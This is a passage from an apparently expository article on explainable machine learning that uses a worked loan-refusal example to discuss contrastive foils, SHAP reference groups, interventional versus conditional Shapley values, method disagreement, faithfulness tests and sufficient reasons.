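| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 15 | 37% |
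| Mistral-7B | 6 of 15 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 15 | 3% |

With three options per vignette, random guessing would produce about 5 matches, so Qwen did no better than chance. Llama and GPT-5.2 often chose the same foil as people, but their choices were only weakly related to their own judgments of what could have happened. In a second analysis, of the individual answers, those judgments predicted every model's foils worse than treating the three options as equally likely. All four models date from 2025 or earlier and had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first, so later models may do better. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people who ask a chatbot why-questions may need to state the foil.

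An explanation needs a stated foil too. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) point out in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that readers supply a missing contrast themselves. A reader told that an image classifier recognised striped fur may assume the contrast is with plain fur when it is actually with dotted fur. The reader will then wrongly predict what the classifier does with a plain-coated animal.

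Some methods have a built-in foil. SHAP's influence scores add up to the difference between a person's output and the average output. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), they therefore answer the question "why this output rather than the average one?", even though no possible case may have the average output and nobody may have expected it. Ana's influence scores add up to −12, which matches the 12 points by which she fell short only because the average applicant happens to score 60, the same as the threshold. If the average had been 65, her scores would have added up to −17, though she would still have missed the threshold by 12.

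### The reference group and the inputs that may vary

Even with "approved" as the foil, the lender still has to decide which approved people to compare Ana with. In *The Explanation Game* (2019), the analyst first writes a contrastive question, which fixes the reference group, and only then computes and summarises influence scores. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) shows why the order matters. Asking why a lender rejected someone when it accepted similar applicants is different from asking what separates that person from accepted applicants in general, who may be nothing like them. Ana loses the most points on income when compared with all applicants, on the landline when compared with people like Ben, and on savings when compared with the average approved applicant (8 points, versus 7 for income and 6 for the landline). A lender that reports only her "main factor" could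 therefore truthfully name any of the three.

To find out what an input contributes, a method has to vary it, and it can do so in several ways. It can change Ana's record to show a landline and leave her income and savings as they are, which raises her score by 10. It can compare her with applicants who have landlines, in which case the difference will be larger than 10 if those applicants also tend to have more savings. Or it can estimate what would happen if she had a landline installed. If the installation took 500 from her savings, her score would rise by only 9.

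*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) calls these approaches marginal, conditional and interventional, and treats each as suited to a different question. The marginal approach suits questions about the model itself. The conditional approach suits questions about the wider system, where impossible combinations of facts could cause trouble, and the interventional approach suits questions about causes. The lender should record what it varied and what it held fixed as well as the approach's name, because Sarpong and Commey use "interventional" for what *Rational Shapley Values* calls marginal.

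Some inputs are beyond a person's control. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) suggests choosing a comparison case that has the same values as the person on those inputs, so that the explanation attributes none of the decision to them. If no telephone company serves Ana's building, the lender can compare her with someone who also has no landline, which limits the explanation to income and savings.

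### The use, the claim and the test

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explanation of a model as a representation of the model in some language, for an audience and a purpose. It counts a model as explainable only if some representation is accurate, understandable to the audience and successful in its purpose. Nobody can judge that success if the purpose is missing from the record. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) is more demanding because it treats an explanation as information meant to improve someone's performance on a decision task. On that view, "transparency" is too vague an entry for the use field, but "deciding how much to save before reapplying" would be specific enough.

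The claim is what the explanation commits its provider to. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, discusses language models that offer explanations of human choices, such as choices between gambles. A model's rationale might mention loss aversion, attention and social norms together. Wang warns that the model can get credit for explaining whichever of these later fits the data, unless researchers name the target in advance. A lender that cites "your overall financial position" has the same freedom, because the phrase covers income, savings and almost anything else an auditor might find.

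Wang also asks whether a weaker rival could pass the same test. Suppose a lender tests its notices by asking applicants whether the reasons sound plausible. A clerk who wrote "insufficient income" on every notice might do quite well without opening a file. Recomputing the scores would expose the clerk as soon as the lender refused someone with a high income and no savings. The lender should also write down what would count as failure before it runs the test. Otherwise, it can look at a bad result and decide that it was close enough.

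### Existing forms

Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards written for the person who receives the explanation. Their sample card for a loan applicant, based on a German credit dataset, begins with the refusal and suggests opening a savings account and putting 100 Deutschmarks in it. The card then gives the conditions under which the advice holds, which they work out from the model's behaviour around the suggested change. Saving more than 100 marks is fine, and housing and other loans make no difference, but the applicant must not open a checking account. A new job or another dependant may also alter the result. The card ends by describing similar applicants who would get the same advice.

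Few people would guess that opening a checking account could hurt their chances. The provider can find this out by examining the model, so Günther and colleagues make the provider responsible for telling people. The provider has to design each card for a particular method and use. A doctor reading SHAP values can even learn from their card that the plot on it doesn't show how the prediction changes.

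The loan card doesn't record what the applicant asked, so an applicant who wanted to know why a friend got a loan would receive qualified advice about saving. That advice also relies on her recorded data being correct. The card has no field for a test or a failure result, and it doesn't include a warning that the bank may have replaced its model by the time she reapplies.

Sarpong and Commey wrote their checklist for researchers who publish influence scores. Its ten items fall into three blocks:

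- *the question*: the model and its output, the features and how the researcher displays them, and the reference group;
- *the method*: how inputs vary, how the method samples cases, which mathematical properties it has, and how large its approximation error is;
- *the evidence*: a check using a randomised model or randomised data, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

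They call a score reported without such choices "underdetermined", because different numbers could fit the same description. Their worked example, for a credit-risk model, takes one paragraph. The output is the probability of default, and the reference group is a sample of 1,000 records from the training data. One weakness the example lists is that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated, which makes the scores understate the two variables' joint effect.

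One aim of the checklist is to let a reader decide whether the scores are appropriate for "the user's question", but it has no item for who the user is or what the question was. The foil appears only indirectly, through the reference group. The example also gives an error of 0.012 on a measure of faithfulness but no maximum acceptable error, so a reader can't tell whether the scores passed.

Wang proposes a six-row reporting pattern that is better on this point. Its rows cover the level of the claim, the target, the evidence, the weaker rival accounts, how the evidence distinguishes the proposed account from those rivals, and the scope. It also has no row for the audience or the use, which is understandable in a form meant for scientific papers.

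### Two records for one refusal

Suppose Ana wants to apply again next year and asks how much more she must save. The lender's notice to her gave insufficient income and the missing landline as the principal reasons, and an auditor asks whether those were the two largest. Here are the complete records, with income and savings in thousands as before.

| Field | For Ana | For the auditor |
|---|---|---|
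| Output | The decision | The score, 48 |
| Foil | Approval | The average applicant's score, 60 |
| Reference group | None; the comparison is with the threshold of 60 | All applicants: income 46, savings 5, landline 0.4 |
| Inputs that may vary, and how | Savings only; income stays at 40 and the landline at "no" | All three, one at a time, each set to the average while the others stay as recorded |
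| One case or many | This application | This application |
| Audience and use | Ana, deciding how much to save before reapplying | The auditor, deciding whether to report the notice as inaccurate |
| Claim | Savings of 10 instead of 4 would have brought approval, and a smaller amount would not | Ana lost 6 points on income, 4 on the landline and 2 on savings |
| Test | Run the lender's live model with savings of 10 and of 9.9; check the recorded 4 against a bank statement | Recompute the averages from the applicant files, then the three differences |
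| Failure | A refusal at 10, an approval at 9.9, or a statement that doesn't show 4 | Savings costs her more than either stated reason, or the losses don't add up to 12 |

Ana's record has "none" under reference group because a blank could mean somebody forgot to fill it in. Ana's answer and the auditor's are both correct, but each would mislead the other reader. Income ranks first in the auditor's figures, yet if Ana raised her income to the average of 46, she would score 54 and the lender would refuse her again. Ana's answer covers only savings, which the notice didn't mention, so an auditor who received it might wrongly conclude that the notice had left out the main reason.

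Ana doesn't need to see the whole form. The lender could tell her that it would have approved this application with savings of 10,000 and no other change, that saving more would also have worked, and that it may use a different formula next year.

### Cost, and who picks the question

Filling in these two records takes little work because the formula has only three terms. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that with a complex model, the provider must run additional analyses around each case, though software can then insert the results into a text template. A lender could also reuse much of a record for every applicant who asks the same question. Choosing the comparison is harder to automate. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* notes that this takes mental effort, and that sometimes no choice is more compelling than another. It is then more honest to report the answer under more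 than one comparison. Whether the extra work is worthwhile is uncertain, because Günther and colleagues leave user studies of their cards to future research.

A more serious worry is that the provider will pick the easiest question and document it thoroughly. Suppose the lender would rather not draw attention to its landline rule. It can compare Ana with the average approved applicant, which ranks the landline last of the three inputs, and then send a notice that gives only the first two as reasons. The lender could still fill in every field of the record truthfully, and it might not be acting in bad faith. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest, but haven't tested, that explainers may favour foils for which they have a coherent answer.

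Putting the person's own words at the top of the record would let readers see when the lender has switched questions, as when "Why did Ben get a loan?" appears above an answer about savings targets. Completing and dating the record before the computation would stop the lender from trying all three reference groups and keeping the one it likes best, though a lender that knows its formula well could still guess which group to choose.

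Someone other than the lender therefore has to set part of the question. The American commentary on refusal notices does this to some extent with its two reference groups. Colorado has gone further on data. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 banks there must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and give them a way to correct mistakes. A Colorado bank could still choose a convenient comparison, but Ana would see the savings figure it had on file whichever question it answered.

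## Reporting which observations mattered

To learn which facts counted most against Ana, an auditor needs an influence score for each fact, measured from a stated reference value. Ana's scores are easy to find because the lender's formula only adds up a separate contribution from each fact. In most models, the effect of one input also depends on the others, so the difference between a person's result and the reference result can be divided among the inputs in more than one way.

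### Sharing out a difference

If the average applicant's values are replaced with Ana's one at a time, the score falls from 60 to 54 with her income, then to 52 with her savings and to 48 with her missing landline. These changes of −6, −2 and −4 would be the same if the values were replaced in any other order.

Now suppose the lender added a 10-point bonus for having both a landline and savings of at least 5. Ben would score 70 and Ana would still score 48. If we turn Ben's application into Ana's by changing savings first, the score falls by 12 points (2 for the savings and 10 for the lost bonus), and changing the landline then lowers it by another 10. In the other order, changing the landline lowers the score by 20 and changing savings lowers it by only 2. There is no basis in the model for preferring either order. Averaging the two gives 7 points for savings and 15 for the landline, which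 add up to the full 22-point difference.

That average is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of players who cooperate. For input i out of n inputs, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the person's values and the rest are missing, so the second bracket is how much the output changes when input i is added to those in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With three inputs in total, this share is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S holds one input and 1/3 when S holds two. SHAP applies this formula to a model's predictions.

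Shapley proved that only this rule has four attractive properties, which Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) set out in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*. The shares add up to the whole, players who always contribute equally get equal shares, a player who never contributes gets nothing, and the shares for a combination of games combine in the same way. These properties alone don't make the scores trustworthy, because they govern only the averaging, as Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) point out in *Beyond Shapley Values*. The properties don't determine v, the output when inputs are missing, and no method of averaging can correct a badly chosen v.

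*Integrated Gradients* divides the difference another way. It moves all the inputs together in a straight line from the reference values x′ to the person's values x, and adds up how steeply the output f responds to each input along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the person. The slopes in Ana's formula are always 1, 2 and 10, so the result is again −6, −2 and −4. The two methods can differ when inputs interact. If a model computes a²b and both inputs go from 0 to 1, Integrated Gradients credits a with 2/3 and b with 1/3, while the Shapley value gives each 1/2. Integrated Gradients also needs a model with usable slopes, which rules out decision trees, because their output moves in jumps.

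### Ana against two groups

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives a shortcut for calculating Shapley values when a formula only adds weighted inputs. An input's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the person's value for that input and the average.

| | Income | Savings | Landline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against all applicants | 1 × (40 − 46) = −6 | 2 × (4 − 5) = −2 | 10 × (0 − 0.4) = −4 | −12 |
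| Against approved applicants | 1 × (40 − 47) = −7 | 2 × (4 − 8) = −8 | 10 × (0 − 0.6) = −6 | −21 |

Savings moves from last place to first because approved applicants differ from the rest mostly in their savings, and the formula counts savings double.

Even the sign can change. An applicant who earns 46.5 gets +0.5 for income in the first comparison and −0.5 in the second. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* warns that an input can look as if it protected someone from refusal merely because the person's value is better than the typical one.

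On real data, the effect of the reference group varies. *The Explanation Game* examines a model, trained on loans from the online lender Lending Club, that scored a high-income borrower's risk of default at 0.28. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00. Compared with accepted applicants, they contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, so a reader who saw only the first comparison would have wrongly dismissed them. The number of recently opened accounts contributed most in both comparisons. In *Do not explain without context* (2021), one borrower's scores looked much the same against all customers as against those who had repaid, because the large majority of customers had repaid.

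Mathematics doesn't determine which reference group to use. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), a proposal for American refusal notices, takes its reference point from the region of cases the model accepts. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) considers two ways of picking references from applicants who narrowly passed, and acknowledges that neither follows from Shapley's rule.

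An average over a reference group can also hide how much the individual comparisons differ. Ana's −4 for the landline averages a difference of 0 from the six in ten applicants who also lack one and −10 from the four in ten who have one, so no comparison with an actual applicant gives −4. *The Explanation Game* found a worse case in a model of hourly bicycle rentals. For one prediction, the hour of the day had the largest influence of any input in over 60% of the comparisons with single reference cases, but its average influence was tiny because positive and negative differences cancelled out.

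### Two meanings of a missing input

Shapley's formula requires the model's output when some inputs are missing, but the model can't run without a value for every input. The *interventional* version, which *Rational Shapley Values* calls marginal, fills in the missing inputs with values from the reference group, regardless of the person's known values, and averages the outputs. The *conditional* version averages only over members of the reference group who share the person's known values.

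Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a model that has two yes/no inputs. The inputs are always identical, and each is "yes" half the time. The model reads only the first and returns 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". For a case with two yeses, the average outputs are:

| Known inputs | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
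| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the interventional column, the first input adds 0.5 in either order and the second adds nothing, so their scores are 0.5 and 0. In the conditional column, the first input can be inferred from the second, so whichever comes first in the order adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each input scores 0.25, so the second input gets half the credit even though the model never uses it.

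Janzing and his co-authors argue that this makes the conditional version wrong for explaining a model. They separate a person's real characteristics from the numbers someone enters into the program. The characteristics may affect one another, but only the entered numbers cause the output. To find the effect of one number, an analyst should therefore set it and leave the others distributed as usual, as the interventional version does. This requires no theory of how landlines, income and savings are connected in the world.

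The original SHAP paper defined its scores conditionally and used the interventional calculation as an approximation. According to Whitehouse and colleagues, the main software packages now use the interventional version, and SHAP's inventors now accept it. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, adds that with two correlated inputs, conditional scores are the average of the scores obtained by assuming that the first causes the second and those obtained by assuming the reverse, but correlation alone supports neither assumption.

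*The Explanation Game* illustrates the practical harm with a removal firm whose model recommends every man and no women. Nine in ten applicants are men, and all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the conditional scores are 0.05 each for sex and lifting ability, as if the model weighed both equally. The interventional scores are 0.10 for sex and 0 for lifting ability.

The argument for conditioning is that replacement, which fills gaps without regard to the known values, can produce impossible people, such as Rozenfeld's example of a child under 16 with a driving licence. No such people appear in the model's training data, so its output for them may be meaningless. Rozenfeld considers this a practical problem that better data or models can reduce. *Rational Shapley Values* suggests that users and regulators may even want to know how a deployed model treats unlikely cases.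 Conditioning avoids impossible people, but as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* points out, it requires a separate model of how the inputs are related.

A better reason for conditioning, given by Chen and colleagues, is that the analyst may care more about the data than about the model. They took gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a sparse model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional scores ranked more of the 40 genes near the top than interventional scores did, because they shared credit with genes the model had dropped. This is useful to a scientist choosing which genes to test next. Conditional scores can also draw attention to stand-ins for a characteristic that the developer left out, though Chen and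 colleagues note that ordinary correlation analysis can do this too.

For bank loans they recommend the interventional version. In their test on Lending Club data, they ranked each applicant's inputs by both kinds of score and set the top ones to their averages, one after another. Predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. But the test favoured that ranking, because in a linear model an interventional score is exactly the change that comes from setting an input to its average. The better argument is simply that Ana asked about the lender's model, and the interventional version gives no credit to facts the model ignores. (*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) brings in assumptions about what causes what in the world, which is another question.)

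### When methods disagree

SHAP has many alternatives. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists and found that 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction. Twenty-one had seen the methods disagree. Most cared about which inputs ranked highest, their order and their signs, and 24 thought the raw numbers weren't comparable between methods.

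The researchers then compared six methods. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values. LIME makes altered copies of a case and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. The other four use slopes: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies), gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients. They tried these on two tables of personal data, one text dataset and one set of images:

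- *Criminal defendants, seven inputs.* With a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for multiple defendants.
- *German credit applicants, 20 inputs.* Disagreement was generally stronger than for the defendants.
- *News articles.* For most pairs, fewer than a tenth of the 11 top words appeared in the same position in both rankings.
- *Images.* LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well when they scored large patches (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

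The study's best-known figure is that 86% of responses showed practitioners using arbitrary rules of thumb or not knowing how to resolve disagreements. This figure needs care because it represents 12 of the 14 participants in an online study who said they had met such disagreements at work. Seven of the 12 had personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no solution. The other two participants suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

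Some of this disagreement is what one should expect from methods that measure different things. Three of them give these exact results for Ana:

| | Income | Savings | Landline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Gradient times input | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| SHAP, against all applicants | −6 | −2 | −4 |

The landline ranks first, last and second. The gradient is the number of points that one more unit would add, so it depends on the units. If income were in pounds rather than thousands of pounds, its gradient would be 0.001 instead of 1. Gradient times input compares Ana with someone who has no income, savings or landline. On the defendants' data, Krishna and colleagues found that the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This pattern suggests that the four methods measure two different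 quantities more than it suggests that they are unreliable.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) later found a similar split between SHAP and LIME on credit data. The two methods' overall rankings shared eight of their top ten inputs but ordered them differently. The correlation between the two orders was 0.43, which is too uncertain to show much with only eight inputs. The rankings clearly differed at the top, though, because the input LIME ranked first was eleventh for SHAP.

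Some disagreement between explanations does not come from the question. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) grouped a numerical input, age, into bins and measured how much its score changed. The score changed 3.0 to 14.1 times as much with SHAP as with LIME, though part of that gap may come from how the two methods define their scores. But when the researchers repeated each method on the same case, LIME varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP. Stating the question would not remove that variation, so anyone using LIME should run it several times.

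### A rising plot and a falling prediction

Analysts often plot an input's SHAP values for many people against the input itself. Günther and colleagues imagine a doctor who sees such a *dependence plot* for age in a heart-disease model. The points rise from left to right, so the doctor concludes that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older. But in one of their examples, the prediction falls when they increase the patient's age and keep everything else fixed.

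A model with two yes/no inputs is enough to produce this. Suppose it gives the following risk scores, and a quarter of patients fall into each group:

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Without angina | 10 | 20 |
| With angina | 32 | 30 |

The average prediction is 23. For a younger patient with angina, the SHAP values are −0.5 for age and +9.5 for angina, which give a prediction of 32. For an older patient with angina, they are +0.5 and +6.5, which give 30. The SHAP value for age is 1 higher for the older patient, but the prediction is 2 lower. This is because the age score gives equal weight to the average effect of age across all patients, which is to raise risk by 4, and its effect among patients with angina. The rest of the change appears in the angina score, which the age plot doesn't show.

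This can't happen in an additive model, where each input contributes separately. Ana's SHAP value for savings against all applicants is 2 × (savings − 5), regardless of her income or landline. The plot is therefore a straight line, and each extra thousand in savings raises both her SHAP value and her score by 2 points. For other models, Günther and colleagues suggest adding the actual changes in prediction for similar people to the same plot. If those changes vary widely, the reader shouldn't use the plot to predict the effect of a change. They also cite a proof that SHAP values need not reveal anything about how a sufficiently complex model behaves.

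### Deciding what is material

An influence score is rarely exactly zero, so a lender that reports "the factors that mattered" needs a cut-off, which means little unless the lender also states the reference group. Suppose the lender calls an input material if it lowered Ana's score by at least 3 points compared with all applicants, a quarter of the 12 points by which she fell below their average. Income and the landline qualify, but savings does not. Compared with approved applicants, all three qualify, even if the lender raises the cut-off to a quarter of the 21 points by which she fell below that group's average.

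It also means little without the uncertainty. A lender may estimate the averages from a sample, and *The Explanation Game* gives a simple 95% confidence interval for the resulting score:

average score ± 1.96 × standard deviation / √N

where N is the number of reference cases and the standard deviation measures how much the score varies from one to another. Suppose applicants' incomes have a standard deviation of 20 and the lender samples 100 of them. Ana's loss on income is then 6 ± 3.9 points, so the lender can't be confident that it reaches 3. Her loss on the landline is 4 ± 0.96, which just clears the cut-off. The smaller loss passes and the larger one doesn't, because landlines vary less in their effect on the score. With 2,500 applicants, the income figure would be 6 ± 0.8 and would pass too.

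Ignoring the error from sampling reference cases can even give an input's score the wrong sign. For the bicycle model, the hour of the day had a score of −10 with 100 reference cases, with an interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. At the time, the official KernelSHAP software warned users against using more than 100 references. Complex models have a second source of error, because software usually samples the possible orders of inputs instead of trying them all.

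Whitehouse and colleagues worked out confidence intervals for the average size of an input's SHAP values across a population. Developers often use that average to decide which inputs to keep. Ana could not use these intervals to judge how certain her own scores are, and their version of the average describes how inputs relate to outcomes in the data, not the output of one lender's model.

The lender should also say what it counts as one input. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* groups related credit records into six blocks and scores each block as a whole, so exact calculation takes only 64 runs of the model for each reference. But a block's score is generally not the sum of the scores its fields would get separately. A large score for revolving credit also doesn't show whether the applicant's trouble was a high balance or a low limit, which a refused applicant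 would need to know.

### Testing by removal

If an input mattered, removing it should change the output. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three tests based on this idea. *Comprehensiveness* removes the inputs that an explanation names and checks that the output drops. *Sufficiency* keeps only those inputs and checks that the output stays about the same. *Infidelity* alters the inputs by various amounts and measures how poorly the explanation's influence scores predict the resulting changes in the output. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

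Suppose a lender gives 10 penalty points for a bankruptcy, a court judgment, or both, and 2 more for a recent change of address. An applicant with all three has 12 points. Removing the bankruptcy changes nothing, because the judgment still adds 10 points, while removing the change of address takes off 2. An explanation that names the address therefore scores higher on comprehensiveness than one that names the bankruptcy. But the bankruptcy alone would give 10 points and the address alone only 2, so the explanation that names the bankruptcy scores higher on sufficiency. Shapley values give 5 points each to the bankruptcy and the judgment and 2 to the address. Someone who checked them by removing one input at a time would wrongly conclude that the two largest values were mistakes.

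The infidelity test can also fail a correct explanation. It multiplies each score by the change in the input, so it treats scores as slopes. Ana's gradient of 1, 2 and 10 would pass perfectly, but her SHAP values of −6, −2 and −4 would fail, although they are exactly right as shares of the difference between her and the average applicant.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the word "faithful" does not specify what an explanation claims, so this must be determined from the setting before anyone chooses a test. Comprehensiveness is suitable if a refusal notice means "without this, you would have had fewer penalty points", while sufficiency is suitable if it means "this alone would have given you most of them".

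Two older problems remain even with the right test. Removing inputs, like the interventional version of SHAP, can create cases unlike any the model learned from, so a drop in the output may only show that the model handles unfamiliar cases badly. Replacing the removed inputs with realistic values helps, but testers then have to report which values they used, because a test that uses the same replacements as the explanation will tend to favour that explanation.

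The other approach is to remove the input from the training data and retrain the model, a procedure called Remove and Retrain, or ROAR. The new model never meets a strange gap, but it is a different model. In Janzing's example with two identical inputs, a retrained model could read the second input instead of the first and perform just as well. The test would suggest that the first input didn't matter, when the original model had read nothing else. (Running the explanation method on a randomised model checks for a different fault.)

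### Which past cases mattered

"Which observations mattered?" can also refer to the past borrowers whose data a lender used to learn its formula. An analyst computes influence scores for inputs by varying Ana's application while keeping the model fixed. To measure the influence of a training example, the analyst instead keeps her application fixed, removes the example from the training data, refits the model and compares the two models' results for her.

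Suppose the lender had set the landline bonus from its records, in which 90 of 100 past borrowers with a landline repaid and 80 of 100 without one did. The difference is 10 percentage points, so the bonus is 10 points. If one landline owner who repaid were removed from the records, the rate in that group would be 89 out of 99, or 89.9%. The bonus would fall to 9.9, Ben would score 59.9 and the lender would refuse him. Ana's score would stay at 48 because she has no landline. Influence scores for income, savings or landlines would not show that a single past borrower can decide Ben's case and have no effect on Ana's.

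Refitting a complex model once for every past borrower takes a lot of computation, and chance in the training can outweigh the effect of removing any one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared 50 models trained on a breast cancer dataset, using pairs of closely correlated inputs that published studies had ranked with SHAP. The order within the pairs flipped at rates of 28% to 48%, where 50% would be a coin toss. The paper attributes this to the training seed, the number that starts the random choices made in training. If a lender drops one borrower, retrains once and sees two correlated inputs change places, the change may be unrelated to that borrower. The lender would first have to retrain several times on the full data to learn how often the two inputs change places anyway.

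## Stating the rule or threshold that settled the decision

Influence scores divide up the difference between Ana's score and other people's, but they don't show the lender's threshold. Someone who asks what settled her refusal may want to know that threshold (60), how far below it she scored (12 points), or which facts about her were enough for a refusal regardless of the rest.

The distance between a score and the threshold shows how large an error in the score could be without changing the decision. If the lender recorded Ana's savings as 4 when they were really 9, her correct score would be 58 and the lender would still refuse her. Ben, who has exactly 60, would lose his loan if his income were a few pounds lower. Points are an arbitrary unit, though. If a lender multiplied every score and the threshold by ten, Ana would be 120 points short, but every decision would stay the same. Neither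 the threshold nor the distance shows which facts about Ana settled the refusal.

### Facts that are enough for a refusal

A sufficient reason is a smallest set of a case's facts that fixes the decision whatever the other facts are. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call it an abductive explanation. Let v be the person's case, κ(x) the decision for any case x, and S a set of inputs. Then S is sufficient if

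for every possible case x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v)

and it is a sufficient reason if removing any input from S would break this condition.

We can find Ana's sufficient reason by starting with all three of her facts and checking whether the refusal stands when each one varies. If the landline varies, her score reaches 58 at most, so she is still refused and the landline can be dropped. Savings and income must both stay, because savings of 10 or an income of 52 would bring approval. Her sufficient reason is therefore an income of 40 and savings of 4.

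A lower income or lower savings never helps an applicant under this formula, so this reason extends to a general rule. The lender refuses everyone whose income plus twice their savings is less than 50, with or without a landline. From 50 up to 60, it approves only applicants with a landline, and from 60 upwards it approves everyone. Ana's total is 48. Ben's is 50, so he needed his landline, and the sufficient reason for his approval contains all three of his facts.

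The phrase "whatever the other facts are" needs a stated range of values for those facts. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) defines every explanation relative to a stated set of circumstances. Suppose the loan is open only to people with savings under 10. An income of 40 and no landline would then also guarantee a refusal, since no permitted amount of savings could raise the score to 60. The landline, which was not part of Ana's reason before, is now part of a second reason. A lender that tells her the landline made no difference therefore has to say what range of savings it assumed.

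When a decision has several sufficient reasons, hearing only one can also cause trouble for the person affected. Take the lender that gives 10 penalty points for a bankruptcy, a court judgment or both, and suppose it refuses anyone with 10 points. For an applicant with both, either fact is a sufficient reason for refusal. A notice that names only the bankruptcy would be correct, but she could clear it, apply again, and be refused again because of the judgment.

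### The quarrel over SHAP

Compared with the average applicant, Ana lost 4 points on the landline and 2 on savings, yet her sufficient reason includes savings and leaves out the landline. Marques-Silva and Huang call an input *relevant* if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason and *irrelevant* otherwise. Equivalently, a relevant input belongs to some smallest set of inputs whose change could reverse the decision. They argue that influence scores mislead people whenever an irrelevant input outranks a relevant one.

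Their revised article, *Explainability is Not a Game* (2024), uses a small college that predicts how many extra-curricular activities each student will take up. The model predicts 1 for every honours student. For other students it predicts 7 if they study arts and come from an urban household, 4 if they study arts and don't, and 0 otherwise. Consider an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences. Her honours status alone guarantees the prediction of 1. If all twelve combinations of facts are equally likely, the average prediction is about 1.42, and her SHAP scores are in the top row here:

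| | Honours student | Urban household | Studies sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model as described | 0 | 0.08 | −0.50 |
| Same model with 7 and 4 lowered to 3 and 2 | 0.28 | 0.03 | −0.22 |

The fact that determines her prediction gets a score of zero. In the bottom row, the same fact gets the largest score, although the only predictions that changed were those for arts students without honours, who have little to do with her.

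This example is constructed, so it matters how often the problem occurs. Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant yes/no functions of four yes/no inputs. In 61.72% of the functions, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one for at least one case. But their counts imply that this happened in only about 10% of all cases, and an irrelevant input had the largest score in only 0.16%. The rate can be higher in real models. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) checked a published medical decision tree that uses nine facts such as age, vomiting and neck stiffness, and found the problem in 151 of its 768 possible cases, or about 20%.

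Defenders of SHAP have mostly replied in general terms. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) quote researchers who accept that SHAP has limitations but point to its 34,000 citations and the discoveries it has contributed to. Létoffé and colleagues fairly reply that popularity can't establish rigour. Christoph Molnar, a statistician, gives a more practical defence in Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* He once got a shock from a toaster but still thinks toasters are worth having, and an explanation method that misleads in some situations may likewise do more good than harm. He concedes that measuring this would be hardly feasible. He adds that SHAP values match what the formula does in additive models. They do in Ana's case, but the landline still outranks savings because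 the formula only produces a score, and the decision also depends on a threshold.

In SHAP's defence, the honours student's scores explain why her prediction is 1 and not 1.42, while her sufficient reason explains why it is 1 and not some other number. If SHAP instead scores the answer to "is the prediction 1?", with 1 for yes and 0 for no, her honours status gets 0.5 and the other two facts get zero, so the scores no longer conflict with the sufficient reason.

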